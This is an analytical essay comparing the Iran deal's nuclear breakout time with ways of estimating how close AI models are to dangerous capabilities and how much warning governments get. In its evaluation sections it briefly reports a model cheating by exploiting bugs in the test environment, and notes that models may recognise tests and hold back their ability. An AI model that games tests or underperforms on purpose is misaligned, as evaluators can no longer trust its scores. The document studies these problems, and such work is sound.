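The 2015 deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's enrichment capacity and uranium stockpile. Under its text, which the UN Security Council attached to *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for ten years. For 15 years, it could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium gas, enriched to at most 3.67%. Surplus centrifuges went into storage under IAEA monitoring.

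Together, the limits on centrifuges and the stockpile raised the estimated breakout time from two to three months to about a year. Halving the number of centrifuges would only have doubled it to four to six months, so the rest of the increase had to come from the stockpile limit. The permitted 300 kg of gas was about two-thirds uranium by weight and contained roughly 7 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would have had to enrich much more uranium from its natural state.

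Negotiators chose a one-year breakout time based on how long a response would take. The April 2026 version of the Congressional Research Service brief cites Jon Wolfsthal, an Obama administration official, who wrote that the goal was to leave enough time "to generate an international response". Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer, by contrast, didn't guarantee any fixed amount of time.

The estimate was always inexact because it depended on how efficient Iran's newer centrifuges were, how many would break and how quickly engineers could rearrange them to enrich uranium further. Officials also kept the same figure when the inputs changed. An interim deal had removed Iran's stock of 20% enriched uranium before 2015, but in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No better deal to find White House advisor claims*, a presidential adviser still puts the breakout time in 2015 at two to three months.

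### Inspections, reports and sanctions

The deal gave the IAEA a long-term presence in Iran, with electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. Inspectors also monitored the supply chain, and were to track Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and key centrifuge parts for 20.

The IAEA's director general reported regularly to the agency's board of 35 countries, which meets every quarter, and to the Security Council where appropriate. The director general could also report at any time if there were reasonable grounds for concern. Governments could therefore discuss Iran's programme without waiting for proof that Iran was making a weapon.

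The parties to the deal also reviewed it themselves through a Joint Commission. The commission's rules, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), called for meetings every quarter and whenever a member requested one. Ministers were to meet at least every two years and make decisions by consensus.

If the commission and the ministers couldn't settle a complaint, a party could take it to the Security Council. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, six earlier sanctions resolutions would automatically come back into force. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and no member could veto their return. Hickey (2020) calculates in *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* that the whole process could take as little as 65 days.

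Restoring sanctions would have taken just over two months, well within a one-year breakout time. If inspectors had needed a month to notice that Iran was racing to produce enough material for a bomb, governments would have had 11 months of warning, which would have left almost nine for the restored sanctions to work. With a one-week breakout time, Iran could have produced the material before inspectors visiting monthly noticed anything.

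### From one year to no usable figure

The United States left the deal in May 2018, when Iran was still keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019.

| Date | Estimated breakout time | Iran's programme at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim deal | 2–3 months | Over 10,000 centrifuges, about 200 kg of gas at 20% |
| January 2019 | About 12 months | Within the deal's limits |
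| June 2020 | 3–6 months | Over 1,000 kg of uranium at 2–4.5% |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | Stockpile and centrifuges well above the limits |
| May 2025 | "Probably less than one week" | Enough uranium for several bombs if enriched further |

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. It signed an agreement on resuming inspections in September but ended it in November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

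According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the first strikes began. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By June 2026, the agency could not give the stockpile's current size, composition or location. It also did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, because Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021. Outside inspectors therefore no longer have either figure they need to calculate a breakout time.

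In September 2026, Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that the IAEA believed more than 200 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% remained at one site. US and Iranian officials say Iran has not resumed enrichment. But Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared the day before the first strikes. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the quarter before the board's November meeting.

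A negotiated agreement could lengthen Iran's breakout time again. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a June memorandum between the United States and Iran under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, undoing some of the enrichment work. But RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that in November a senior Iranian official repeated that the uranium would not leave the country.

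### How governments used the number

According to the Arms Control Association, supporters of the 2015 deal presented the estimated breakout time of 12 months as a success, while critics complained that the deal achieved "only" 12 months, and only for the first decade. The United States later left the deal while the estimate was at its longest.

Iran's estimated breakout time fell to about a week by March 2022, but Israel and the United States didn't attack for another three years. In 2025, US intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a weapon.

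The review process also allowed governments to move faster than they did. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the dispute process on 14 January 2020. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that they extended the discussions nine days later, then indefinitely on 4 February. The six sanctions resolutions did not come back into force until September 2025, after the first strikes.

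The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, because Iran hadn't explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The agency's statute required the board to report the breach to the Security Council. The UK Government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) recounts how the board repeatedly put off the report to give Iran time to cooperate. In September 2026, 15 months after the finding, the board voted 23 to three to make the report. Russia and China voted against it, and either can veto any action in the Security Council.

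Iran may have used the measure too, by shortening its breakout time as a bargaining tactic. The Arms Control Association argued in 2020 that Iran was exceeding the limits in small, reversible steps, which it announced to the IAEA in advance, to press the other parties for sanctions relief.

### Three objections

Breakout time includes producing the material for a bomb but not building the weapon. When the negotiations ended in 2015, US intelligence estimated that building the weapon would take about a year, and that Iran could do this while enriching the uranium. The total time to a finished weapon was therefore about as long as the slower task. In April 2022, an American official still estimated about a year for building the weapon. On these estimates, the fall in breakout time from a year to a week barely changed the time to a first weapon.

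Defenders of the measure reply that producing the material is the hardest stage and the easiest to watch. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* notes that a state could hide the later work more easily. Once Iran had the material, governments would have had to intervene without knowing how far the later work had progressed. This is a good reason to base the warning on the material stage, but it doesn't justify calling a one-week breakout time "a week from a bomb".

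The one-year estimate also assumes that Iran would use its known plants. The Congressional Research Service judges in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that the IAEA would almost certainly detect this, so Iran would probably use secret sites instead.

The deal guarded against a secret plant by monitoring the supply chain. Such a plant would need uranium and centrifuges, and inspectors who tracked both had a chance of noticing if any went missing. This protection weakened in February 2021, when Iran stopped the extra monitoring. In November 2024, the IAEA's director general told its board that the agency had lost continuous knowledge of Iran's centrifuge production (IAEA, 2024).

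A third objection is that a state may remain able to build a nuclear weapon quickly without building one, a condition called nuclear latency. US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had the technical ability to build a bomb but hadn't decided to do so. Breakout time can't show whether such a state intends to remain without a bomb or is waiting for a good moment to build one.

Limits on centrifuges and uranium partly answer this objection, because even coming close to the line violates them. But they can't remove what engineers have learned. American officials said that even if Iran had returned to the 2015 limits, its breakout time would have been less than a year, because it had gained experience with better centrifuges. The limits were also temporary, and the first were due to expire in January 2026.

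### What AI has in common with enrichment

The calculation worked because inspectors could count the material, visit declared sites and rely on well-understood physics. AI offers only part of this.

A country that wants another kilogram of enriched uranium has to enrich it, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. The closest thing to a countable material in AI is the stock of training chips, but better algorithms keep reducing the number needed for a given ability. If nuclear weapons improved as fast as algorithms do in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a significant quantity of 25 kg would shrink to about 8 kg after one year and 3 kg after two.

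The largest data centres are also hard to hide, so states could declare them much as they declare enrichment plants. A review of progress towards a ceiling would need these declarations and a right for inspectors to enter, but no international agreement yet requires states to provide either. METR's staff could work inside Anthropic only because the company agreed. Once a developer releases a model's weights, people can improve and use the model at undeclared sites.

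Physicists can calculate that enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%, even though 20% sounds less than a quarter of the way there. AI has no comparable calculation, so examiners could not determine how much work remained when Claude Opus 4.6 was completing, on average, half the steps of AISI's simulated attack.

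## Estimating a capability before its first success

Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium long before it had enough for a bomb. Testing an AI model on a complete dangerous task often gives no comparable measure of progress, because every attempt fails until the model is close to the prohibited capability. A model that succeeds only occasionally can therefore score zero, the same as a model that cannot do the task.

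### What a run of failures rules out

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent run, the chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, a reviewer can rule out any value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The highest success rate that remains possible is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failed | Success rate still possible | Cost at $85 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $850 |
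| 30 | 9.5% | $2,550 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $8,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $25,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $255,000 |

(The Clopper–Pearson interval for The Last Ones gave 31% after ten failures because it reserves half of the 5% error for the lower end.)

Beyond about 30 runs, the limit is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many runs. That is affordable for a cyber range, where a full-length run costs $85, but not for laboratory work. The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so showing that fewer than 1% of novices succeed would take about 300 people and $3.7 million, even if all of them failed.

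Even a 3% success rate is dangerous if an attacker can try many times.

Better statistics can help a little. HiBayES, a framework from UK AISI, is meant for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each. It analyses related tests together, so results on one inform the estimate for another. How much this helps depends on how similar the tests are.

### Splitting the task into milestones

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate success rates too low to observe directly. The first divides the task into milestones that an agent must pass in order. Examiners start the agent at each milestone as if it had already completed the earlier ones, usually by giving it a correct solution that a person wrote. They then multiply the results:

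P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ given Mₙ₋₁)

An agent that passes each of four milestones 20% of the time completes the whole task about once in 625 runs. Starting ten short runs at each milestone, 40 in all, would produce about two successes per milestone, enough for a rough estimate. On The Last Ones, by contrast, every run begins at the first step, so if a model stalls at step 11, its runs provide no information about step 25.

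Milestones are informative even if every start fails. In one of the DeepMind team's tasks, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra both failed all ten starts at each of the four milestones. The team calculated with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing one full attempt was below 1 in 2,700. At the same confidence level, forty failures on the whole task would have shown only that the success rate was at most 8.8%. The 1 in 2,700 figure depends on extra assumptions, including that success at one milestone is independent of success at the next.

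Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know the risk over many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that this depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Let p be a small chance of passing any one of k milestones, and B the number of attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. The chance of finishing is then approximately

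- B × p^k if each failure sends the agent back to the start;
- (B × p)^k ÷ k! if the agent keeps all its progress.

With p at 0.1%, four milestones and 100 attempts, these come to about 1 in 10 billion and 4 in a million.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this reasoning to the DeepMind record of 40 failures. If the agent starts over after each failure, the record is enough to show that the risk of completion stays below 1% over 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record is enough to show this for only ten attempts. The difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that an agent with a million attempts has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing, examiners would need about 1,200 failures if it starts over each time and 16 million if it keeps its progress.

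Real attacks probably fall somewhere in between. An intruder who trips an alarm may lose access to a machine but keep the passwords stolen from it.

The calculation also assumes there is no other route to the goal, and that the agent does no better in a real attack than from a prepared start. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the milestone tests themselves can't confirm these assumptions.

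### Counting an expert's hints

The DeepMind team's second method measures how much help an agent needs to finish. At each step the model generates several possible next actions, and software ranks them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. Choosing the action at position i costs

log₂(i × (i + 1)) bits

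The first action on the list therefore takes 1 bit, the second 2.6 and the third 3.6. Examiners convert the total number of bits into a success rate by raising 1/2 to that power. If the expert picks the first action, then the third, then the first again, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

This method works for tasks that don't divide neatly into milestones, and it can draw out behaviour that the model would rarely show unaided. But it is slow, because the expert has to read several options at every step. It also underestimates reliable agents, because each step counts as at least one bit of help even when the agent's first option is right. An agent that would get ten easy steps right every time is given an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024.

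### A test against known success rates

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked both methods on ten ordinary tasks that the models of the day could sometimes complete. They ran GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 100 times on each whole task to find the actual success rate, then 100 times from each milestone. For the hint method they used three runs per task, with 16 options at every step. These are four of the ten tasks:

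| Task | Actual success | Milestone estimate | Hint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number eight times | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Following clues through text files | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Changing, running and changing a program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Both methods underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, and on seven of them the actual rate lay outside the milestone method's 97.5% interval. Underestimates are dangerous in a safety test because they make the model look further from the prohibited capability than it is.

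Multiplying the milestone probabilities gave estimates that fitted nine of the ten tasks when Højmark and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone in order. The estimates were wrong when only the final answer counted, because agents also reached it by other routes.

The hint method did much worse, and its estimates bore little relation to the actual rates. Højmark and colleagues left out runs in which the agent failed even with help, which should have raised the estimates, but the estimates were still far too low. The researchers also showed that no formula can fix the method, because adding enough trivial steps to an easy task raises its bit count to that of a hard one.

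The test used 2024 models and tasks on which success was far more common than a dangerous first success would be. The estimate for the hardest task was about 30 times too low, but that comparison rests on three successes in 100 runs. Nobody can run the same check on a task that models complete once in a million tries. A reviewer could still use a milestone estimate as a rough lower figure for the success rate, and the limit from failed full runs as an upper one.

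*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used the past results of 38 models to compare six ways of predicting an agent's score. Some methods predicted the score directly from a model's release date or training computation. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it to a score. Such a forecast needs some scores above zero to fit a curve, so for a task that every model fails, it would have to use a curve fitted to an easier task.

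### Elicitation and the budget behind a score

None of these methods corrects for weak elicitation. A thousand runs with poor tools would produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

METR's guidelines (2024) recommend letting the model compute for longer and managing long tasks better so that the agent doesn't lose track of earlier work. If a developer has several versions of a model or its agent software, examiners should use the one that performs best. A new model that is noticeably worse than its predecessor at basic skills such as following instructions or using its tools needs more work before anyone relies on its score.

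Agent software can matter as much as the model. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a 2026 blog post, argues that much of the practical improvement in AI programming between April and December 2025 came from products such as Claude Code and Codex, which METR's standard tests don't use. Users can't easily separate the software's effect from the model's, because Claude Opus 4.5 and a major update to Claude Code both arrived in November. The same uncertainty affects any test that uses simpler software than the public has.

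In a July note, METR (2026) plots an AI system's score as a curve against its budget of money, tokens or time, and draws a second curve for people doing the same task. A single score is one point on that curve. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. The gap is 6.9 points with no time limit, but it would probably be wider if examiners stopped both models after 40 minutes.

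Speed alone can change the result when an agent's chance of success is near zero. OpenAI says that Astra and its updated agent software complete tasks on another test 1.9 times as fast as before. If an agent has a 2% chance per attempt and time for ten attempts, it succeeds at least once 18% of the time. At 1.9 times the speed, it has time for 19 attempts and succeeds at least once 32% of the time, even though its chance per attempt is still 2%.

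Forecasters can allow for this by making two predictions. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a summary of the 2025 forecasting study, describes a separate "high-elicitation" forecast based on the best published scores. One test, RE-Bench, had no such scores, so the researchers left it out. New tests of dangerous abilities are likely to lack them too, because few teams have yet tried hard to score well on those tests.

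Models also increasingly recognise tests and may not show their full ability in them, and extra runs don't correct for that.

### When tests become too easy

Epoch AI points out that saturated tests are as uninformative as tests that every model fails, and that models now move quickly through the useful range in between. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security test ExploitBench.

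The formula for runs that all fail also applies to runs that all succeed. After 100 successes in 100 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as 97%, and showing 99% reliability would take about 300 successes in a row. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring such high reliability would require many more tasks.

METR's time horizon, an indicator many people rely on, shows the effects of saturation. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to the test being nearly saturated. She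 adds that long tasks are scarce and that METR more often has to guess how long a person would need for them. David Rein of METR, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

Choices that once made little difference also began to matter:

- A new set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days, as METR (2026) reported in January.
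- In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed older ones less.
- In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

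In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. But harder tasks can again produce scores of zero. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. That result doesn't show how close the models came.

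Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because METR needs to know how long people take to complete them. Suppose an evaluator pays three experts $100 an hour to attempt each of 50 tasks. If each task takes half an hour, this costs $7,500. If each takes a 40-hour week, it costs $600,000, and some of the experts will fail.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low, which is about four months of progress at the current pace. This matters little for following the trend, but the full error would carry over to a treaty limit set at a particular time horizon.

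METR has other measures for abilities that its time horizon covers poorly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, built with Epoch AI, in which an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. It also describes eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could finish MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks but did much worse at challenges that required strategic judgement or stealth, a difference that a single overall figure would not have shown.

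### What to include in a report of a model's position

A government told that a model "did not complete the task" also needs to know how hard the examiners tried and what the failures rule out. A defensible report would include at least five things, illustrated here with an invented model and a simulated attack that has four milestones.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | No successes in 100 full runs; milestone estimate 0.24%, probably too low |
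| Interval | Up to 3.0% from the full runs; about 0.1% to 0.8% from the milestones |
| Budget | 100 million tokens and $85 per full run |
| Effort spent | Three engineers for six weeks; the last two weeks doubled success at the third milestone |
| Untested conditions | Larger budgets, human help, live defenders, progress kept between runs |

The milestone estimate of 0.24% is the product of the success rates from 50 starts at each milestone, which were 20%, 40%, 10% and 30%. It is compatible with the 100 failed full runs, since a model with a 0.24% success rate would fail all 100 about 79% of the time. The examiners should publish both figures, because the full runs can't detect a small chance of success and the milestone estimate leaves out routes that bypass the milestones.

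The report should also include the scores at each milestone, the rules for handling suspected cheating, and the result with and without the suspect runs. For time horizons, Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots so that readers can see whether longer tasks are harder for the models.

The entry on effort is easy to leave out, but it shows whether the estimate has settled. In the example, two weeks of work doubled success at the third milestone to 10%. If two more weeks doubled it again, the overall estimate would rise to 0.48% with no change to the model's weights. An examiner who stopped while results were still improving should say so and give the results from before and after the last round of work.

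## How much warning the indicators give

Governments need to know how much time they have, but most indicators measure ability. If an indicator doubles at a steady pace, the conversion is simple:

warning time = (doublings left × doubling time) − testing interval − reporting delay

Suppose a treaty sets its line at a time horizon of 40 hours, and the best model has a time horizon of 5 hours. Reaching the line takes three doublings. The testing interval counts in full because, in the worst case, a model passes the early-warning threshold the day after a test. The reporting delay runs from the date of the test to the day governments receive a result they can rely on.

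| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time for three doublings | 24 months | 14 months |
| Less a three-month testing interval | 21 months | 11 months |
| Less a four-month reporting delay | 17 months | 7 months |

These doubling times are AISI's November 2025 and February 2026 estimates for cyber tasks. The second is about 40% shorter than the first, but it gives almost 60% less warning because the testing interval and reporting delay stay the same. At METR's latest doubling time for software tasks, 3.6 months, the warning would be less than four months.

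A four-month reporting delay is realistic. Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August 2026, and The Next Web notes that it covered the period to 15 July. METR published its outside review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after that period ended. Mowshowitz remarks that even the first month of that delay now seems long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier. An indicator that doubles every 4.7 months rises by about 73% in 113 days.

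The previous review took almost as long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and METR published its review of the model's risk report on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR agreed that the risk was very low partly because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating research in any key field since its release. That kind of evidence exists only after a model is in use, so it can't contribute to a warning.

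### How long governments take to act

Governments act fastest when they have agreed on a procedure in advance. The Iran deal allowed sanctions to return in as little as 65 days. The deal took about 20 months to negotiate after the interim agreement of November 2013. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it in April 2021.

Seventeen months of warning would therefore be more than enough time to use an existing power but probably too little to negotiate a new treaty. Seven months would be enough only to use the existing power.

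The same formula can be used to set the early-warning threshold. The table gives the factor by which the threshold must be below the line, assuming the same seven months of testing and reporting delays.

| Time needed to act | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 5.2 | 17 | 39 |
| 20 months | 10 | 54 | 181 |

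If the limit is set at 40-hour tasks, the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every 4.7 months, and acting takes a year, the alarm would have to trigger at tasks of about 2.4 hours. Many harmless models would also pass that level, and governments would have to respond to an ability that looks modest.

An error in the model's measured time horizon also changes the amount of warning. METR's time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which equals 1.2 doublings, or 5.7 months at the 4.7-month pace. The seven months of warning could therefore be anywhere from about 6 weeks to 13 months. ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests the horizons are likely too low, because METR averages only successful human attempts. Including the failed ones would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the line stayed at 40 hours, that correction would remove about two months of warning.

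### The warning in each AI case

The AI cases so far gave between no warning and more than a year, as far as anyone can tell.

| Indicator | First clear movement | Line or threshold reached or disputed | Warning obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component skills for replication | Best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025 | Disputed; Opus 4.6 (February 2026) usually started a copy of another model on easy targets | About 10 months from AISI's first published tests; none if the Fudan result of December 2024 counts |
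| Steps completed on The Last Ones | November 2025: 11 of 32 | April 2026: first full completions | 5 months by release dates, less by publication dates |
| Completions of Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, the first model to succeed | Same model; whether the network was "hardened" is disputed | None from this range |
| Written biology tests | Early 2024: models overtake experts | Novice threshold not ruled out in May 2025; met in Anthropic's judgement in September 2026 | Over a year to the first date, 16 months more to the second |
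| Laboratory trial with novices | No clear effect on the main measure | Unknown for 2026 models | No answer |
| Rate of progress at Anthropic | April 2026, with Mythos Preview; in hindsight, October 2025 | Doubling plausible by July 2026; declared in November | 3 to 7 months for the threshold; no answer for full automation |
| Pretraining loss | Faster fall since early 2026 | No agreed limit | No answer |

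The Last Ones is the clearest case because the same test recorded both the alarm and the crossing of the threshold. Its five months of warning would have been too short for a review body that tests every three months and takes four months to report.

Biology provided the longest warning, largely because written tests are much easier than laboratory work.

### The Mythos Preview jump

The formula assumes steady progress, but progress in April 2026 was not steady. A 2026 essay, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, examines the scores Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview on the AECI, its general capability index. Anthropic's graph shows Opus 4.6 at about 153 in February and Mythos Preview at about 161 two months later.

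The "over eight months" in the essay's title comes from a fitted line. If the trend changes at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, 4.28 times as fast, so two months at the new pace equal about 8.6 months at the old one. But the eight-point gain on the graph equals only about six months of earlier progress, and the essay says this reading may be off. Anthropic later placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of schedule. Adding the two months that had passed gives about seven. The jump was large by all three methods, but "over eight months" is the highest estimate.

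A jump of that size would use up most of a short warning. If a reviewer expected seven months of warning and a model then made six months of progress in two, the warning would be four months shorter. If the model made 8.6 months of progress in those two months, about two weeks of warning would remain.

The slope also depends heavily on where the trend is assumed to change. If the change comes one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the new slope is 28.8 points a year, only 1.86 times the old one. Later scores fit this gentler slope much better. The steep slope, extended from April to early October, gives a score of about 195, while the gentler one gives 175 and the old trend 169. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 4", trained in September and October, scored 178.6, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026).

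Projecting from a jump is just as risky with time horizons. The essay converts the jump into a time horizon of about 87 hours and considers a scenario, which its author thinks unlikely, in which that figure doubles every month. Models would then complete tasks of more than 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. In November, METR measured GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on its new tasks at about one working week.

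METR couldn't check the 87-hour figure in April because too few of its tasks were long enough. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and that METR called measurements in this range "unstable". The jump therefore took models beyond the range METR's test could measure well, at the point when a reviewer most needed an accurate measurement.

The cause of the jump matters as much as its size. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and published no details. Mythos Preview also appears to belong to a new, larger tier of models, so a one-time increase in training scale may explain part of the gain. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. The essay's author therefore considered the jump a likely outlier. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it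 might be the start of a faster trend driven by Anthropic, but that it was too early to tell. METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled came seven months after the jump, and some of the competing explanations still fit the data.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Researchers have debated for years whether sudden jumps in ability are real or come from how tests are scored. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On several tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. If dangerous abilities behave this way, tests of small models give no warning.

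Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in measured ability are often created by the scoring. For example, if a ten-token arithmetic answer counts only when every token is right, gradual gains in per-token accuracy can produce a sharp rise in the score. A model that gets each token right 70% of the time scores about 3%, while one at 90% scores about 35% and one at 97% scores about 74%.

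"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability result from how answers are scored, using arithmetic with the GPT-3 family of models. Giving credit for nearly right answers turned the sharp rise into a smooth one. Testing with many more questions showed that small models that had seemed to score zero occasionally succeeded. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also made vision models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly enough.

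Critics answered that the harsh score is often the one that matters. A nearly correct exploit may fail, and a government cares whether an attack works. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also found jumps that remained under continuous scores. On some tasks, models performed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then improved.

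Both sides are probably right about different tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation fits the rise from 16% to 81% on Palisade's replication task, where small gains at every stage compound. It fits the Mythos jump less well, because the AECI combines many tests and should smooth out sudden changes in any one. Partial credit restores lost warning only if someone knows the task's parts in advance, which was true of The Last Ones but not of Zero Energy.

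Giving models extra training on a task can also provide warning, by bringing out the ability before they can do the task unaided. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that this training moved the jump in ability to weaker models, and that the size of the shift helped predict where the jump would occur without it. On standard benchmarks, the method sometimes predicted the jump from models trained with a quarter of the necessary computation. If effective computation grows ninefold a year, a fourfold gap lasts about seven and a half months. The same testing interval and reporting delay would leave about two weeks of warning.

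### How accurate forecasts have been

Forecasts that extend an existing series of scores have been fairly accurate over short periods. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by the start of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 81% by then, and Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, so the predicted date was at most about three months too early.

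Experts who relied on judgement did worse at predicting how AI would perform on a biology test. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on troubleshooting questions only after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done so. A review body that trusted the experts would have believed it had at least five more years.

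Forecasters have also greatly overestimated how many novices with AI models would finish a laboratory trial, the one run by Active Site. They may expect too much of people using the models even when they underestimate how well the models do on exams.

It has also been hard to predict the effect of AI on research. In April 2026, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's staff estimated in an informal poll with 130 responses that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would require roughly ten times that gain, making staff about forty times as productive. By autumn, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, while staff informally reported being about twelve times as productive, a figure that Cotra cites. If these rough figures are right, Anthropic had thought the threshold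 was 3.3 doublings of productivity away when it was only about 1.6 away.

METR's researchers were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That forecast may still be right, since METR's range of plausible values includes 1.3, but METR's central estimate is much higher.

These examples are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they suggest that a review body should record its forecasts with dates and ranges, extrapolate from measured scores where it can, and add a separate allowance for the step from a score to a real consequence.

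### Unreleased models and open-weight copies

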